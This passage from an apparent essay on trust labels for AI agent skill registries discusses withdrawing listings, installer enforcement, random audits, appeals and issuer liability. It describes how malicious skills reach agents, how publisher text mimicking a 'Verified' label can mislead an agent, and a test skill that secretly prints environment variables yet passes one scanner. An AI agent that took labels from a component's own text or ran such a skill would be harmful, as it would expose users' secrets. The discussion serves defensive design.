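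Withdrawal should be just as visible. Most website seals vanished after a failed scan. On ClawHub, a listing may instead be held, hidden, quarantined or revoked, and OpenClaw advises users not to install a release in any of these states. Keeping a page for the withdrawn version, with the date and reason but no download, would be most informative. That page could unfairly damage a publisher if the scanner was wrong, so it should also show whether an appeal is under way.

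Removing a listing does not protect people who have already installed the component. After the Paperclip attack, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that users still had to delete the skills themselves. As a partial solution, OpenClaw's software can send ClawHub a list of up to 100 installed skill versions and receive the current verdict on each. But this helps only if the software checks regularly and alerts the user.

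An installer could also disable a withdrawn skill automatically. That would stop an attack sooner, but a false alarm could interrupt many people's work at once. Regular lookups reveal to the registry which skills each user has. To avoid this, the registry could publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes, which every installer can download and compare with its own records.

### Labels for software to enforce

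OpenClaw's installer already acts on some of ClawHub's labels. It refuses to install community skills that ClawHub has marked malicious or blocked. For a "Review" result, it prints a summary and a link, then continues installing. An organisation can add its own policy that allows, warns about or blocks a skill. After a warning, someone at the keyboard must type the skill's name to proceed, and the installer's "force" option cannot override a block.

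Enforcement by the installer works even if people don't notice a badge, but the installer also acts automatically on the scanner's mistakes. If ClawHub misses a malicious skill, the installer lets it through. Official publishers also skip this check, so an attacker who took over an official account would skip it too.

An installer could enforce most of the rewritten label. It could reject files with the wrong hash, refuse an expired result and give the skill only the access listed. The access limit is the most valuable of these because it still works when the scanner is wrong. The example skill could contact ClawHub and VirusTotal, but could not send the user's key to any other site. However, some useful skills need broad access, and people would learn to click "yes" if the installer asked for approval too often.

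VirusTotal (2026) has described two experimental, unofficial community plugins that let an agent look up VirusTotal's findings before it acts. But an agent that reads labels as ordinary text is easy to mislead, because publishers can write text that resembles a label. ClawHub's *Verified Agent Identity 2* audits a skill with "Verified" in its name. ClawHub advises users to review the skill before installing it, because it asks agents to send sensitive identity proofs without enough safeguards. An agent or installer should therefore take a label only from the registry's own records, never from a component's name or description.

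### Giving issuers a reason to be accurate

OpenClaw pays for ClawHub's scans itself, so it lacks the seal companies' reason to be lenient. But a registry that pays for scans has a reason to prefer cheap ones over thorough ones. A registry that charged publishers could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the assessor itself and paying the same fee whatever the result.

Random audits would show whether the labels deserve trust. Each quarter, outside experts could examine a random sample of labelled components and publish their findings. Examining 300 components at half an hour each would take 150 hours. If the experts found no failures, they could conclude by the rule of three, with about 95 per cent confidence, that the residual risk was below 1 per cent. Sampling components in proportion to their installations would make the result reflect the risk users face.

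OpenClaw has come closest to publishing error rates. Its *ClawScan* (2026) is a public version of its scanning system, with a profile that matches the production settings as of July. When OpenClaw accepts a proposed change to those settings, it tests them on part of SkillTrustBench and saves the dated results. Researchers can run the same test or propose improvements. This is an advance in openness, although OpenClaw is testing its own system on mostly artificial attacks.

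The documentation for this system also includes an example of a scanner missing a problem. The security company Trail of Bits wrote a test skill that is described as summarising a data file but also prints the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. In OpenClaw's sample results, Cisco's scanner rates the skill "SAFE", while SkillSpector recommends caution.

Publishers also need a way to challenge false alarms. OpenClaw's May 2026 guide allowed owners to request a new scan or appeal if they thought ClawHub had wrongly flagged their work. Authors on skills.sh can ask for a correction to their listing, according to the site's *Contact* page. Appeals take staff time, and unlimited re-scans would let attackers keep trying until a malicious skill passed. A registry could limit automatic re-scans and have a person decide further appeals. Publishing the number of successful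 appeals would give outsiders a minimum count of false alarms.

An issuer would have the strongest incentive to keep its label true if it had to pay users harmed by a labelled component. If 1 in 1,000 installations were harmful and the issuer paid $100 for each, the average cost would be 10 cents per installation. But one malicious skill with 10,000 victims would cost $1 million at once, which a free registry could hardly afford without insurance. The issuer would also have to confirm that the component caused each loss. Compensation is therefore more realistic for a paid certificate that covers a few components than for a free "Pass" on tens of thousands.
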